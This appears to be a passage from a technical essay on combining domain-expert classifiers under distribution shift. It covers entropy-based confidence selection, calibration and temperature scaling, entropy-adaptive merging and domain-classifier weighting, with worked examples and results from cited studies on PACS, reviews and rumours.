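If q = p, this loss equals the entropy. If the expert is overconfident, the loss is higher than the entropy. For example, with two classes, an expert that gives its preferred class a probability of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.33. Its mean loss is also 0.33 if it is right 90% of the time, but 0.98 if it is right only 60% of the time. A second expert that gives its preferred class 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an entropy and a mean loss of 0.61. Confidence selection would choose the first expert even when its mean loss is 0.98.

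The rule therefore works only if predictions with lower entropy are more likely to be correct on unfamiliar data, the entropies of separately trained experts are on the same scale, and comparing them is reliable for a single image. Tent's success doesn't show that any of these conditions holds.

### Confidence far from the training data

A mathematical result gives reason to doubt that networks become unsure on unfamiliar inputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a ReLU network makes a very confident prediction on almost any input that is scaled up far enough.

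The proof is short. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiply all the pixel values of an image x by a growing number α. The scaled image eventually enters one region and never leaves it, because it could only keep changing regions forever if there were infinitely many of them or if it returned to one that it had left, which convexity rules out. From then on, the score of class c is

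α(v꜀ · x) + a꜀,

where v꜀ and a꜀ are fixed for that region. Unless two classes have identical v꜀, one class almost always has the largest slope v꜀ · x, and its lead over the others grows in proportion to α. Softmax then gives it a probability that approaches 1. If there are two classes and the lead is 0.5α, for instance, the probability is 0.73 at α = 2 and 0.993 at α = 10.

With several experts, all the entropies approach zero, and the expert whose class scores move apart fastest has the lowest entropy. That speed depends on the size of the network's weights and is unrelated to whether the highest-scoring class is correct.

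Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a limited range. It also doesn't directly cover a shift from photographs to sketches, because a sketch isn't a photograph multiplied by a large number. But networks can still be very confident on noise within the valid pixel range. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixels back to that range. Each of the four networks was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images.

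Their measurements on ordinary images are more relevant. The table shows the mean probability that each network gave to its top class:

| Network trained on | Its own test images | An unrelated dataset | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 classes) | 0.99 | 0.49 (greyscale CIFAR-10) | 0.46 |
| SVHN (10 classes) | 0.98 | 0.73 (CIFAR-10) | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.95 | 0.80 (SVHN) | 0.83 |
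| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.75 | 0.57 (SVHN) | 0.61 |

Trusting the most confident expert makes some sense because confidence falls on unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 network is more confident about a random CIFAR-10 test image than about a random house number 85% of the time. But the size of the fall varies a lot between networks. The three ten-class networks have mean confidences of 0.46, 0.72 and 0.83 on noise, where no answer is correct. If they were experts with the same classes, picking the most confident one on noise would mostly select the third for no good reason.

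These cases are harder than PACS in one respect, because a house number belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. A sketched horse in PACS still belongs to the horse class, and the experts are at least sometimes right on a new domain.

Networks can be trained to be less confident. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and penalized confident predictions on them and on the nearby images where the network was most confident. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, but its confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like its training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that confidence in the original classes then can't become arbitrarily high on inputs far from the training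 data. Paintings may be too close to photographs for this guarantee to have much effect.

More recent work measures *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new hospital scanners, new camera locations and, on DomainNet, a change from photographs to other styles. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models such as CLIP were better calibrated on shifted data than networks trained from scratch. Current experts are therefore probably better candidates for confidence selection than the small networks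 of 2018. But correcting the fine-tuned networks' confidence after training still improved their calibration significantly, so their raw entropies were not reliable estimates of their loss.

### Entropies on different scales

Even an expert that ranks its own predictions well can have entropies that are too low or too high compared with another expert's. Doubling the cartoon expert's scores for the horse sketch, from 1, 2 and 0 to 2, 4 and 0, lowers its entropy from 0.83 to 0.44. The expert still predicts horse, because doubling the scores, like the halving described earlier, changes none of its decisions.

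However, the combined prediction can change. Suppose a second expert predicts dog with an entropy of 0.60. Confidence selection then selects dog before the doubling and horse after it, without further training of either expert.

This happens for any set of scores z that are not all equal. If one multiplies them by β and applies softmax, the entropy H changes at the rate

dH/dβ = −β Var(z),

where the variance is over the classes, weighted by the expert's own probabilities. The variance is positive, so a larger β always means a lower entropy.

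The training recipe affects the scale of an expert's confidence. For example, *label smoothing* replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with 1 − λ + λ/C and the other targets with λ/C, where C is the number of classes. Roschewitz and colleagues used λ = 0.05. With the seven classes of PACS, a network that matched these targets perfectly would have an entropy of 0.25 on even the easiest image, while a network trained with ordinary labels can get close to zero. If two hospitals trained equally accurate experts and only one used label smoothing, confidence selection would usually choose the expert trained without it.

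The less confident model may well be better. Chen and colleagues trained pooled models with and without label smoothing, which makes predictions less confident. Smoothing raised average accuracy on new domains from 79.8% to 81.2% on PACS and from 38.8% to 42.1% on the camera-trap pictures of TerraInc. Picking the model with lower entropy would tend to select the worse one in both cases.

Picking the most confident expert did poorly on PACS, but different training recipes can't explain this, because the experts shared one learning rate and one loss function. Their confidence scales could still differ, since sketches and photographs aren't equally easy to fit.

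The usual correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a model's scores by a number T before softmax, with T chosen to minimize the loss on held-out labelled images. For the expert with doubled scores, the best T would be twice as large, which cancels the doubling exactly. Temperature scaling never changes a single model's predictions, so it preserves that model's accuracy. But it can change which expert has the lowest entropy, and therefore the accuracy of confidence selection.

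### The minimum picks out overconfident experts

Picking the expert with the lowest entropy also makes the rule sensitive to a single bad expert. With two classes, an expert that gives the wrong class 0.9 has an entropy of 0.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while an expert that gives the right class 0.7 has an entropy of 0.61, so confidence selection returns the wrong answer. It therefore fails on the same example where averaging failed, in which one relevant expert gave the right class 0.7 and two off-domain experts gave it 0.1. Confidence selection does choose the relevant expert when the other two give both classes equal probability, but the average was already right in that case.

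Averaging at least lets several experts outvote one. If three experts give the right class 0.7, and a fourth gives it 0.1 and a wrong class 0.9, the right class averages 0.55 and wins. Confidence selection follows the fourth expert, and would even if a hundred others gave the right class 0.7.

Adding experts can make picking the most confident one less reliable. Suppose that on any image, each expert has a 5% chance of making a wrong prediction so confident that it has lower entropy than any correct one. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one expert makes one is 14% with three experts and 40% with ten. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the most extreme of several noisy estimates is likely to be extreme partly because of its error.

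### Entropy-adaptive merging

Entropy has nevertheless worked well in some recent methods. *DaWin* (2024) uses it to measure a model's expertise, and one of its variants picks the most confident CLIP model on ImageNet and shifted versions of it. *DaWin* also interpolates these models' weights, which only works for closely related networks, so their entropies are probably easier to compare than those of independent specialists.

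The best evidence with domain experts comes from Ambekar and colleagues, who use entropy to decide how to merge the experts' parameters. Test images arrive in unlabelled batches of 32, and each batch gets its own merged network. They weight expert k's encoder in proportion to 1/(Eₖ + ε), where Eₖ is the expert's mean entropy over the batch and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the photo, cartoon and sketch experts have mean entropies of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.80 on a batch of paintings, their encoders get weights of about 0.49, 0.39 and 0.12.

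The classification heads, which had drifted furthest apart in training, get separate weights. The method first picks a reference expert, the one with the highest value of

(1/Eₖ)(1 + Cₖ),

where Cₖ measures how little the expert's predictions change when one makes small changes to the images that shouldn't affect the label. Each head's weight is then proportional to exp(−τ|Eₖ − E*|), where E* is the reference expert's entropy and τ controls how quickly the weights fall. Suppose the consistencies are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5. The cartoon expert becomes the reference, with a score of 7.6 against 6.5 for the photo expert, even though the photo expert is more confident. With τ = 5, the head weights are about 0.42, 0.54 and 0.03. Finally, a moving average smooths the weights from one batch to the next.

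Because the formula uses the absolute difference, an expert that is much more confident than the reference loses weight, just as an undecided one does. Unlike confidence selection, this gives some protection against overconfidence, but an overconfident expert can still become the reference. If Cₖ lies between 0 and 1, consistency can at most double an expert's score, so an expert with less than half the entropy of every other always becomes the reference.

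The table shows leave-one-domain-out accuracy in percent with a vision transformer called ViT-B/32:

| Dataset | Difference between domains | Output averaging | Fixed parameter averaging | Entropy-adaptive merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDog (dividing cells) | Tumour type | 89.2 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| Organs (CT slices) | Slicing plane | 69.9 | 66.9 | 70.2 |
| Histopantum (tissue) | Cancer type | 92.2 | 89.5 | 93.9 |
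| ISIC Skin (melanoma) | Hair, rulers and other artefacts | 86.9 | 85.6 | 87.1 |
| Messidor (retinas) | Clinical centre | 49.8 | 49.5 | 52.3 |
| PACS | Style | 80.5 | 83.9 | 86.2 |
| VLCS | Photo collection | 78.5 | 77.5 | 80.3 |
| OfficeHome | Style | 74.2 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| TerraIncognita | Camera location | 30.4 | 27.6 | 32.2 |
| Mean | | 72.4 | 71.7 | 74.2 |

Entropy-adaptive merging also beat five other merging methods on every dataset. With ViT-B/16, a version of the network that divides images into smaller patches, it again came first on all nine datasets and beat output averaging by an average of 2.2 points. On the five medical datasets, however, it led the best competing method by at most 0.6 points with ViT-B/32, and the comparison tables don't include error margins.

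Access to the unlabelled test images alone doesn't explain the gains. AdaMerging, an earlier method, also uses those images, tuning its merging weights on them by gradient descent. With ViT-B/32, it scored 83.3% on PACS and 23.3% on TerraIncognita, both lower than fixed parameter averaging.

But the tables don't include a pooled model. That omission makes sense for the hospitals Ambekar and colleagues have in mind, which can't share patient data. Anyone can pool PACS, though, and a pooled ViT-B/32 might score more or less than 86.2%. The pooled ResNet-50 of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 85.7%, but it is a different network with different pretraining, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. A fair comparison would also let the pooled model adapt to the same unlabelled batches, for example with Tent.

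The tables don't include confidence selection either. Ambekar and colleagues argue against choosing a single expert for each batch, because the test distribution may be unknown, changing or mixed. Their results support using entropy as one input to a merging rule, but provide little evidence on trusting the most confident expert outright.

### Why batches and soft weights help

Averaging entropy over 32 images makes the comparison much less noisy. Suppose a relevant expert's entropy averages 0.5 on the new domain and an irrelevant expert's averages 0.7, each with a standard deviation of 0.4 across images. If the variations are independent and roughly normal, the relevant expert has the lower entropy on only 64% of images but the lower mean entropy in 98% of batches.

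If the two experts are swapped, so that the irrelevant one has the lower mean entropy, the irrelevant expert is chosen for 64% of single images and 98% of batches. Averaging over a batch reduces noise but not systematic overconfidence, so the wrong choice becomes nearly certain.

Soft weights limit the damage when the most confident expert is wrong. If each expert's encoder is weighted by 1/E, where E is the expert's batch entropy, then entropies of 0.33 and 0.61 give the more confident expert 65% of the weight, instead of the 100% it would get under confidence selection. This protection weakens when entropies are very low, because 1/E changes fastest near zero. Two experts with entropies of 0.01 and 0.04 are both almost certain, yet they get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Ambekar and colleagues say that inverse weighting, unlike exponential weighting, avoids concentrating on one expert, but in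 this example weights proportional to exp(−E) would be nearly equal.

They also tested the two parts of the method separately, on batches in which typically 29 of the 32 images came from one class. The parts worked better together than alone. On PACS, entropy weighting alone scored 85.2%, the separate head rule alone 84.3%, and both together 87.3%. On Organs, the scores were 69.8%, 67.8% and 70.7%. These scores are not comparable with those in the main table, because such lopsided batches change the task. If nearly every image shows a horse, the mean entropy indicates which expert is confident about horses specifically, rather than about paintings in general.

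No experiment tests single images or hard selection, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on the batches or on the soft weights. The method also uses one set of weights for each batch. If half of a batch came from one domain and half from another, it would have to use the same merged network for both, and the example in which no fixed weighting works for both inputs would apply again.

The method needs at least as much compute at test time as output averaging. Every expert has to process the batch before the merged network can, and the consistency scores also need predictions on altered copies of the images.

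Ambekar and colleagues list reliance on entropy under severe shift as a limitation and suggest that other signals, such as consistency, could help. The caveat is fair, given Tent's results when adapting from handwritten digits to house numbers.

### Entropy weighting in language models

Soft entropy weights don't always beat equal ones. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained ensembles of six small language models on the BabiStories dataset and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, which shares much of its vocabulary but covers different topics. The ensembles averaged the models' probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word), using weights based on each model's entropy for that token. Cross-entropy was 7.69 with entropy weights and 7.68 with equal weights, and the spread across runs was 0.02 to 0.03. Weights based on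 how far each model disagreed with the ensemble gave 7.67.

Yunis tried temperatures from 0.01 (almost hard selection) to 100 (almost equal weights), and also tried mixing the entropy weights with equal ones. None of these versions beat equal weighting. Yunis suggests in the thesis that a low-entropy model that disagrees with the others may be right or wrong, and that the ensemble has no way to distinguish the two cases.

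This is only indirect evidence about domain experts, because all six models were trained on the same stories. Each model after the first was trained with extra weight on tokens where an earlier model had been uncertain, but that is a much smaller difference than the one between photographs and sketches. A cross-entropy of 7.68 also means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 1 in 2,200. When every member does this badly, weighting them differently may not help much.

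Another problem is that the printed formula makes each model's weight proportional to exp(H/T), where H is the model's entropy, so less confident models get more weight. If the code does the same, the experiment tested the opposite of confidence selection. The rule would still have approached equal weighting at high temperatures, so it is not surprising that its best result was about the same as equal weighting. The null result would then show that favouring uncertain models doesn't help, but not whether favouring confident ones does.

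### When calibration could rescue the rule

Calibrating each expert separately before comparing them can put their confidences on one scale. Adjusting the confidence of the chosen prediction afterwards cannot change which expert was chosen. Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibrating first also worked better on shifted data for ordinary ensembles of three models. Temperature scaling before averaging gave better calibration there than temperature scaling after it, although calibration on familiar data was often worse.

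The temperature is hard to choose. Fitting T for the photo expert on photographs will make its confidence about right on photographs, but probably still too high on sketches. Roschewitz and colleagues improved the calibration of single models under shift by adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images. This worked even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures, but it often made calibration worse for ensembles.

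Another option is to fit the photo expert's temperature on paintings and cartoons, which are outside its domain, instead of on photographs. Roschewitz and colleagues call an earlier method that learns temperatures from several domains highly impractical, because it needs several domains that reliably represent future shifts. Anyone with a collection of domain experts already has several source domains, but these may not represent future shifts reliably. Experiments would have to show whether a temperature that suits the photo expert on paintings also suits it on sketches.

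Good calibration on average still isn't enough. Imagine 100 pictures, 90 of dogs and 10 of horses. Expert A ignores the picture and always gives dog a probability of 0.9, so it is perfectly calibrated. Expert B gives horse a probability of 0.8 on ten pictures, eight of which show horses, and gives dog 0.98 on the other 90, 88 of which show dogs. B is calibrated too, and it gets 96 pictures right. Confidence selection uses A on the ten pictures where B says horse, because 0.9 is higher than 0.8, so it gets only 90 right. The rule requires confidence to be accurate on the particular images where the experts disagree.

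Picking the most confident expert is most likely to work on a mixture target, where each image has an expert from its own domain and that expert is likely to be unusually confident. On a new domain, none of the experts was trained on that domain, and the one with the lowest entropy may only be the one whose confidence has fallen least. Batch statistics can help there if the images in a batch come from the same domain and the more accurate experts are more confident on average.

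People can check that last condition on the source domains before relying on it. With photographs, paintings and cartoons, they can run the photo and painting experts on labelled cartoons, see whether the expert with the lower mean entropy is also more accurate, and then do the same for the other two domains. Hospitals could do this without sharing images, by running one another's models on their own patients and reporting only accuracies and mean entropies. Three source domains give only three comparisons, so passing them all would be weak evidence, but failing even one would be a good reason to go back to equal weights.

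## Weighting experts by a domain classifier

Confidence selection chooses among experts using only their outputs, and in the two-point example both inputs produced the same pair of outputs. A weighting module uses the input itself. The weights should depend on the input because no single expert is best everywhere. Among the PACS stand-ins, the model trained on art did best on photographs and the one trained on sketches did best on cartoons.

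The simplest module is a *domain classifier* whose probabilities serve as the experts' weights, like the one that scored 73.5% on PACS. In theory, the method is much better than that score suggests.

### From domain probabilities to distribution weights

Suppose that a fraction πₖ of the classifier's training images comes from source domain k. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so a perfect classifier outputs the probability that image x came from domain k. By Bayes' theorem, this is

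Q(k | x) = πₖDₖ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼDⱼ(x).

These are the weights of the distribution-weighted rule with its constants zₖ set to πₖ, so the guarantee for a known mixture applies to a mixture with proportions πₖ.

Other mixtures call for other constants, but the classifier doesn't have to be retrained. Dividing each probability by πₖ and multiplying by zₖ gives

wₖ(x) = (zₖ/πₖ) Q(k | x) / Σⱼ (zⱼ/πⱼ) Q(j | x),

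which is the distribution-weighted rule with the constants zₖ. Cortes and colleagues prove a version for imperfect classifiers, in which the classifier's average output for domain k replaces πₖ.

This correction can change which expert gets more weight. Suppose a perfect classifier is trained on 900 photographs and 100 paintings, and an image is four times as probable among paintings as among photographs. The classifier gives "photograph" a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69, because 90% of its training images were photographs. With equal constants, the corrected weights are 0.2 for the photo expert and 0.8 for the art expert.

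Unlike density estimation, a domain classifier doesn't require estimating how probable an image is in absolute terms, because the weights depend only on how probable it is under one domain relative to another. The theory also favours the classifier, for which Cortes and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to ε times the number of domains. For three domains and ε = 0.01, that product is 0.03, compared with 0.32 for density estimates. Other factors enlarge both bounds.

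### Strong results on mixtures

Cortes and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with a domain classifier in place of the density estimates. They trained the classifier on the three experts' concatenated last-layer features, using 6,000 images per domain. The classifier version's accuracy averaged 95.4% over the seven test sets, compared with 94.7% for the density version and 94.6% for the pooled model. It beat the pooled model on all seven, and on each single domain it scored the same as that domain's expert.

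Here, combining domain experts does beat pooling, but it uses three networks instead of one. The domains are also easy for the classifier to tell apart, because SVHN is in colour and the other two collections are not.

Amazon reviews of books and DVDs overlap more. On an equal mixture of the four product categories, the mean squared error was 1.59 with the classifier and 1.65 with either plain averaging or density estimates. The classifier version had a lower error than plain averaging on ten of eleven test sets, though no gap was larger than 0.09, about the spread across random splits of the data. The comparison doesn't include a pooled model.

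All of these test sets were again source domains or mixtures of them, and the guarantee weakens outside those mixtures, as it does for the density version.

### No way to answer "none of these"

A domain classifier's probabilities add up to 1 for any image. Suppose one image has densities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.007 under the photo, art and cartoon domains, and a sketch has densities 10⁻³⁰ times as large. If the three domains have equal shares of the training data, a perfect classifier outputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for both. The cartoon expert therefore gets 70% of the weight for both, even though the first image is quite ordinary and the sketch practically never occurs in any source domain.

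This drawback comes from not having to estimate densities. The total density cancels in Bayes' theorem, which makes the classifier's task easier, but only the total density would have shown that the sketch was unfamiliar.

### Saturation

The weights can also go almost entirely to one expert, even if the classifier is perfect. If the source densities have Gaussian tails, then for an input far from both domains, a small difference between its distances to them decides nearly all the weight, as it did with the density estimates.

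A trained classifier may saturate for worse reasons. If cartoons in the training set tend to have white backgrounds and paintings don't, the classifier can easily separate them by background. Suppose its log-odds of cartoon over art are 20(w − 0.4), where w is the share of white pixels. It gives a typical cartoon with w = 0.6 a cartoon probability of 0.98 and a typical painting with w = 0.2 a probability of 0.02, so it looks excellent on held-out source images. But it gives a pencil sketch with w = 0.95 a probability above 0.9999. The cartoon expert then gets almost all the weight because the paper is white, whether or not it can recognize a horse from its outline.

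The training loss encourages this. Chen and colleagues point out that cross-entropy keeps pushing the score of the correct class upwards and tends to favour dominant features that may reflect simplistic patterns. They were discussing object classes, but photographs and cartoons are probably easier to separate than dogs and horses, so I'd expect

 the pressure to be at least as strong with domain labels.

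Learned weights don't always concentrate on one expert when the data is unfamiliar. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) found that a router over small add-on experts for a language model spread its weights more evenly on harder, more ambiguous inputs. A method that used more experts whenever the router was unsure got 53.1% of those inputs right, compared with 50.3% for always using four experts. But the router was not trained on domain labels, and harder inputs don't necessarily come from a new domain.

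Equal weights would at least be safe, because the module would then average the experts' outputs. On the PACS paintings, the module scored 10 points lower than output averaging, which suggests that its weights there were often far from equal.

### Resembling a domain is different from suiting its expert

Now suppose the domain classifier is right about resemblance. A realistic painting of a dog looks more like a photograph than a cartoon, and the weights are 0.8 for the photo expert and 0.2 for the cartoon expert. The photo expert, which relies on fur texture that the brushwork has destroyed, gives dog 0.3 and horse 0.7. The cartoon expert relies on shape and gives dog 0.9. The weighted average for dog is

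0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42,

so the answer is horse. Equal weights would have given dog 0.6.

The numbers are invented, but the PACS stand-ins show a similar pattern. The model trained on photographs got 59.6% of paintings right, and the model trained on cartoons got 70.4%.

On a mixture target this problem is limited, because the photo expert has a low average loss on images that are probable under the photo domain. On a new domain, a high photo probability from the classifier does not guarantee that the photo expert will do well. The classifier learned features that separate the source domains, while the experts learned features that separate dogs from horses, and these may be completely different. More training images from the same source domains would make the classifier better at telling those domains apart but would not fix this.

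### Pretrained transformers on reviews and rumours

In *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Wright and Augenstein (2020) compared weighting experts by a domain classifier with other weightings on two text tasks. Each expert was a DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, fine-tuned to give a yes-or-no answer. The first task was to decide whether an Amazon review was positive, with 2,000 reviews in each of four product categories. The second was to decide whether a tweet was a rumour, with 5,802 tweets about five news events, such as the 2014 shooting in Ottawa. Wright and Augenstein used each category or event in turn as the new domain and averaged the scores over five random seeds.

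They tried four ways of setting the weights:

- Plain averaging gives every model the same weight.
- Tuned averaging draws a random whole number from 0 to 10 for each model, rescales the numbers to add up to 1, and keeps the set that does best on validation data.
- The domain classifier trains first and then stays fixed while the experts train.
- Attention compares a shared model's internal representation of the text with each model's own representation, using learned matrices, and turns the match scores into weights with softmax.

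The shared model trains on all the source domains and contributes a prediction to every combination except the domain classifier's, which uses only the experts. Most of these "mixtures of experts" therefore contain something very close to the pooled model. Both scores in the table are out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Method | Includes shared model's prediction | Reviews (accuracy) | Rumours (F1) |
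|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | – | 89.5 | 62.3 |
| Plain average, models trained separately | Yes | 90.0 | 62.2 |
| Tuned average, models trained separately | Yes | 90.0 | 61.9 |
| Plain average, models trained as a group | Yes | 89.9 | 64.1 |
| Attention, models trained as a group | Yes | 89.6 | 62.2 |
| Domain classifier | No | 88.8 | 63.8 |

Training the experts as a group means treating each source domain in turn as the unfamiliar one. With that training, plain averaging beat attention on both tasks. Tuning the weights on validation data did not improve the results.

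On reviews, the domain classifier did worst, 0.7 points below the pooled model. Its apparently good result on rumours comes almost entirely from one event, the Ottawa shooting, where it scored 70.8 and the pooled model scored 61.0. Over the other four events, its mean F1 was 60.1, against 61.5 for the pooled model and 63.1 for the group-trained average. The results don't show why Ottawa was different.

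Because the shared model was missing, it is hard to blame the classifier for the result on reviews. The table of results has no row for plain averaging of the experts without the shared model, which would have shown whether the classifier was at fault. The lack of that comparison also weakens the case for averaging, because the average that beat a single pooled network by half a point combined four networks, one of them pooled.

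Wright and Augenstein argue that the experts were too similar for any weighting to help much. They measured how much the experts' predictions on unseen reviews agreed using *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The DistilBERT experts agreed considerably more than experts built from small convolutional networks. Wright and Augenstein suggest that fine-tuning changes a heavily pretrained model only a little, so the experts all end up nearly the same.

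If all the experts rank the same class first, every weighted average of their probabilities does too, so the weights can change the prediction only where experts disagree. But some of the extra agreement follows from accuracy alone. Two classifiers that each classify 90% of reviews correctly can disagree on at most 20% of them, while at 80% accuracy they could disagree on up to 40%. The measurement also covers only reviews, and the weightings differed more on rumours.

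Similarity between the experts can't explain the failure on PACS, where the stand-ins ranged from 44.7% to 68.1% on cartoons. With a spread that wide, the weights could have helped or hurt a lot. Augenstein and Wright later included their text study in their theses, *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) and *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2022), but these report the same experiments and are not replications.

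### Calibrated experts and the routing between them

Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift*, show that whether calibrating each expert first makes a module safer depends on how the module uses its weights. In *hard routing* each input goes to one expert, while in *soft routing* several experts contribute to the same prediction. A domain classifier can do either, by picking the expert for the most probable domain or by weighting all the experts.

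Their analysis is for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture shows a horse. With hard routing, take all the training images that go to expert k and get a probability of p from it. The expert is calibrated if a fraction p of them show horses. The combined prediction is just the chosen expert's output, so it is calibrated too. It stays calibrated on any test data for which

P(horse | expert k, probability p)

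is the same as in training, for every k and p. In particular, the test data can send far more images to one expert and fewer to another. If 0.8 from the photo expert and 0.8 from the cartoon expert are each right 80% of the time, no change in the proportions of the two can alter that.

Each domain expert has to be calibrated on the images the router sends it, which are the images of its own source domain only if the router makes no mistakes.

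With soft routing, many combinations of weights and outputs can give the same final probability. Wong and colleagues call each combination a *configuration*. Errors from different configurations may cancel in the training data but stop cancelling when the proportions of the configurations change. A small example has three equally common groups of images and two experts that always output 0.5.

| Group | Weight on expert 1 | Weight on expert 2 | Combined probability of horse | Actual share of horses |
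|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The overall share of horses is 0.5, so the combination is calibrated. Each expert is calibrated as well, if one counts every image in proportion to the weight the expert gets on it. For expert 1 the share of horses is

(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.5,

and for expert 2 it is the same by symmetry. Now let group B grow to two thirds of the test data, with A and C sharing the rest. The share of horses falls to 0.4 and the combination still outputs 0.5. No image is new, and neither the experts nor the weights have changed.

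Wong and colleagues prove that a soft-routed combination stays calibrated under every such change of proportions only if the output for each configuration equals the actual share of positives in that configuration. This is a much stronger condition than calibrating the experts.

Neither kind of routing has a guarantee on a new domain. For example, if the photo expert gives each sketch in a set a 0.8 probability of showing a horse, but only half of them do, the condition for hard routing does not hold.

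Wong and colleagues tested soft routing on PACS with one domain left out at a time. Their experts were four small classification heads on a shared ResNet-18, trained together with the router on all the source domains, so they were not domain experts. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error, both in percent:

| New domain | Single classifier | Soft routing | Soft routing, experts calibrated separately | Soft routing, robust training |
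|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 94.3 / 3.1 | 94.1 / 3.3 | 94.1 / 2.7 | 93.1 / 1.8 |
| Art | 78.0 / 12.8 | 76.7 / 14.1 | 76.7 / 11.9 | 69.2 / 8.8 |
| Cartoon | 73.0 / 16.6 | 73.2 / 17.1 | 73.2 / 14.7 | 72.3 / 10.8 |
| Sketch | 63.7 / 21.7 | 66.7 / 18.3 | 66.7 / 19.0 | 66.6 / 3.3 |

Calibrating each expert with its own temperature helped a little on three domains and made results on sketches slightly worse. This fits the theory but isn't strong evidence. The single classifier has no router, yet its calibration errors are about as large, so most of the calibration error is probably ordinary overconfidence on unfamiliar images.

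The robust training in the last column weights each example in a batch in proportion to exp(ηL), where L is its current loss and η controls how much more hard examples count. With η = 1, an example with a loss of 2.1 counts about seven times as much as one with a loss of 0.1. This reduced the calibration error on every new domain but lowered accuracy on art by 7.5 points. Wong and colleagues did not train the single classifier this way, so the improvement may have little to do with routing.

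## Training the weighting module for domains it has not seen

A domain classifier trains only on images from domains that have their own expert. A new domain has none, so the classifier never trains for the situation it will face. The main remedy is to treat one source domain as new during training. The weighting module combines the other domains' experts on images from that domain and learns from the error of the combined prediction. This error can be computed because the source images are labeled.

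### Hiding one source domain at a time

Suppose there are experts for photographs, art and cartoons, and the new domain is sketches. In some training steps, the photo and art experts classify a cartoon of a horse and the module weights their predictions, without using the cartoon expert. Other steps treat art or photographs as the unseen domain in the same way. At test time, the module weights all three experts' predictions for the sketches.

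Let sₖ be the module's score for expert k before softmax, wₖ the resulting weight, and pₖ the probability that expert k assigns to the correct class. The combined probability is p = Σₖ wₖpₖ and the loss is −ln p, so

∂(−ln p)/∂sₖ = −wₖ(pₖ − p)/p.

Gradient descent therefore raises the score of any expert that did better than the combination and lowers the score of any that did worse. If the photo expert gives horse a probability of 0.3, the art expert gives it 0.9 and their weights are equal, then p is 0.6 and the derivatives are 0.25 and −0.25, so gradient descent shifts weight to the art expert.

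Guo, Shah and Barzilay (2018), in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation with Mixture of Experts*, trained a weighting module for text this way. One encoder, shared by all domains, turns a text x into a vector E(x), and each source domain has its own softmax classifier on top. A training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled examples from every source domain.
2. Hide domain i, and score how well each of its examples suits each of the other domains.
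3. Turn the scores into weights α(x, l) with a softmax over the other domains only.
4. Compute the loss −ln Σ α(x, l) pₗ(y | x), summing over every domain l except i.
5. Do the same with each other domain hidden, add ordinary cross-entropy for each classifier on its own domain, and update the encoder, the classifiers and the scoring function together.

The scores come from a learned distance between E(x) and the average encoding of a domain. For part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), a smaller distance means a higher score. For classifying reviews as positive or negative, the score is the absolute difference between the review's distances to the domain's positive and negative averages. A single average would work badly here because, in a domain with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, it lies near the decision boundary, where the classifier is least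 sure. If a review's distances to the positive and negative averages are 3 and 1 for books, and 2 and 1.5 for DVDs, the scores are 2 and 0.5, and the book expert gets 82% of the weight.

A review far from a domain can still get a high score, depending on its direction, although Guo and colleagues argue that it gets a low one. If the two averages are at 0 and 2 on a line, a review at 10 is 10 from one and 8 from the other. Its score is the difference, 2, which is the highest possible even though the review is far from both averages. But the score can't keep growing with distance, which limits saturation.

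### Small gains on reviews and a larger one on tagging

Guo and colleagues tested the method on two versions of the Amazon reviews and on web text for tagging. These are accuracies on the new domain, in percent, without any target data in the training loss:

| Task | Best single source | Pooled model | Weighted experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, first version | 82.25 | 83.18 | 84.34 |
| Reviews, second version | 86.58 | 87.94 | 88.76 |
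| Part-of-speech tagging | 88.15 | 88.76 | 90.22 |

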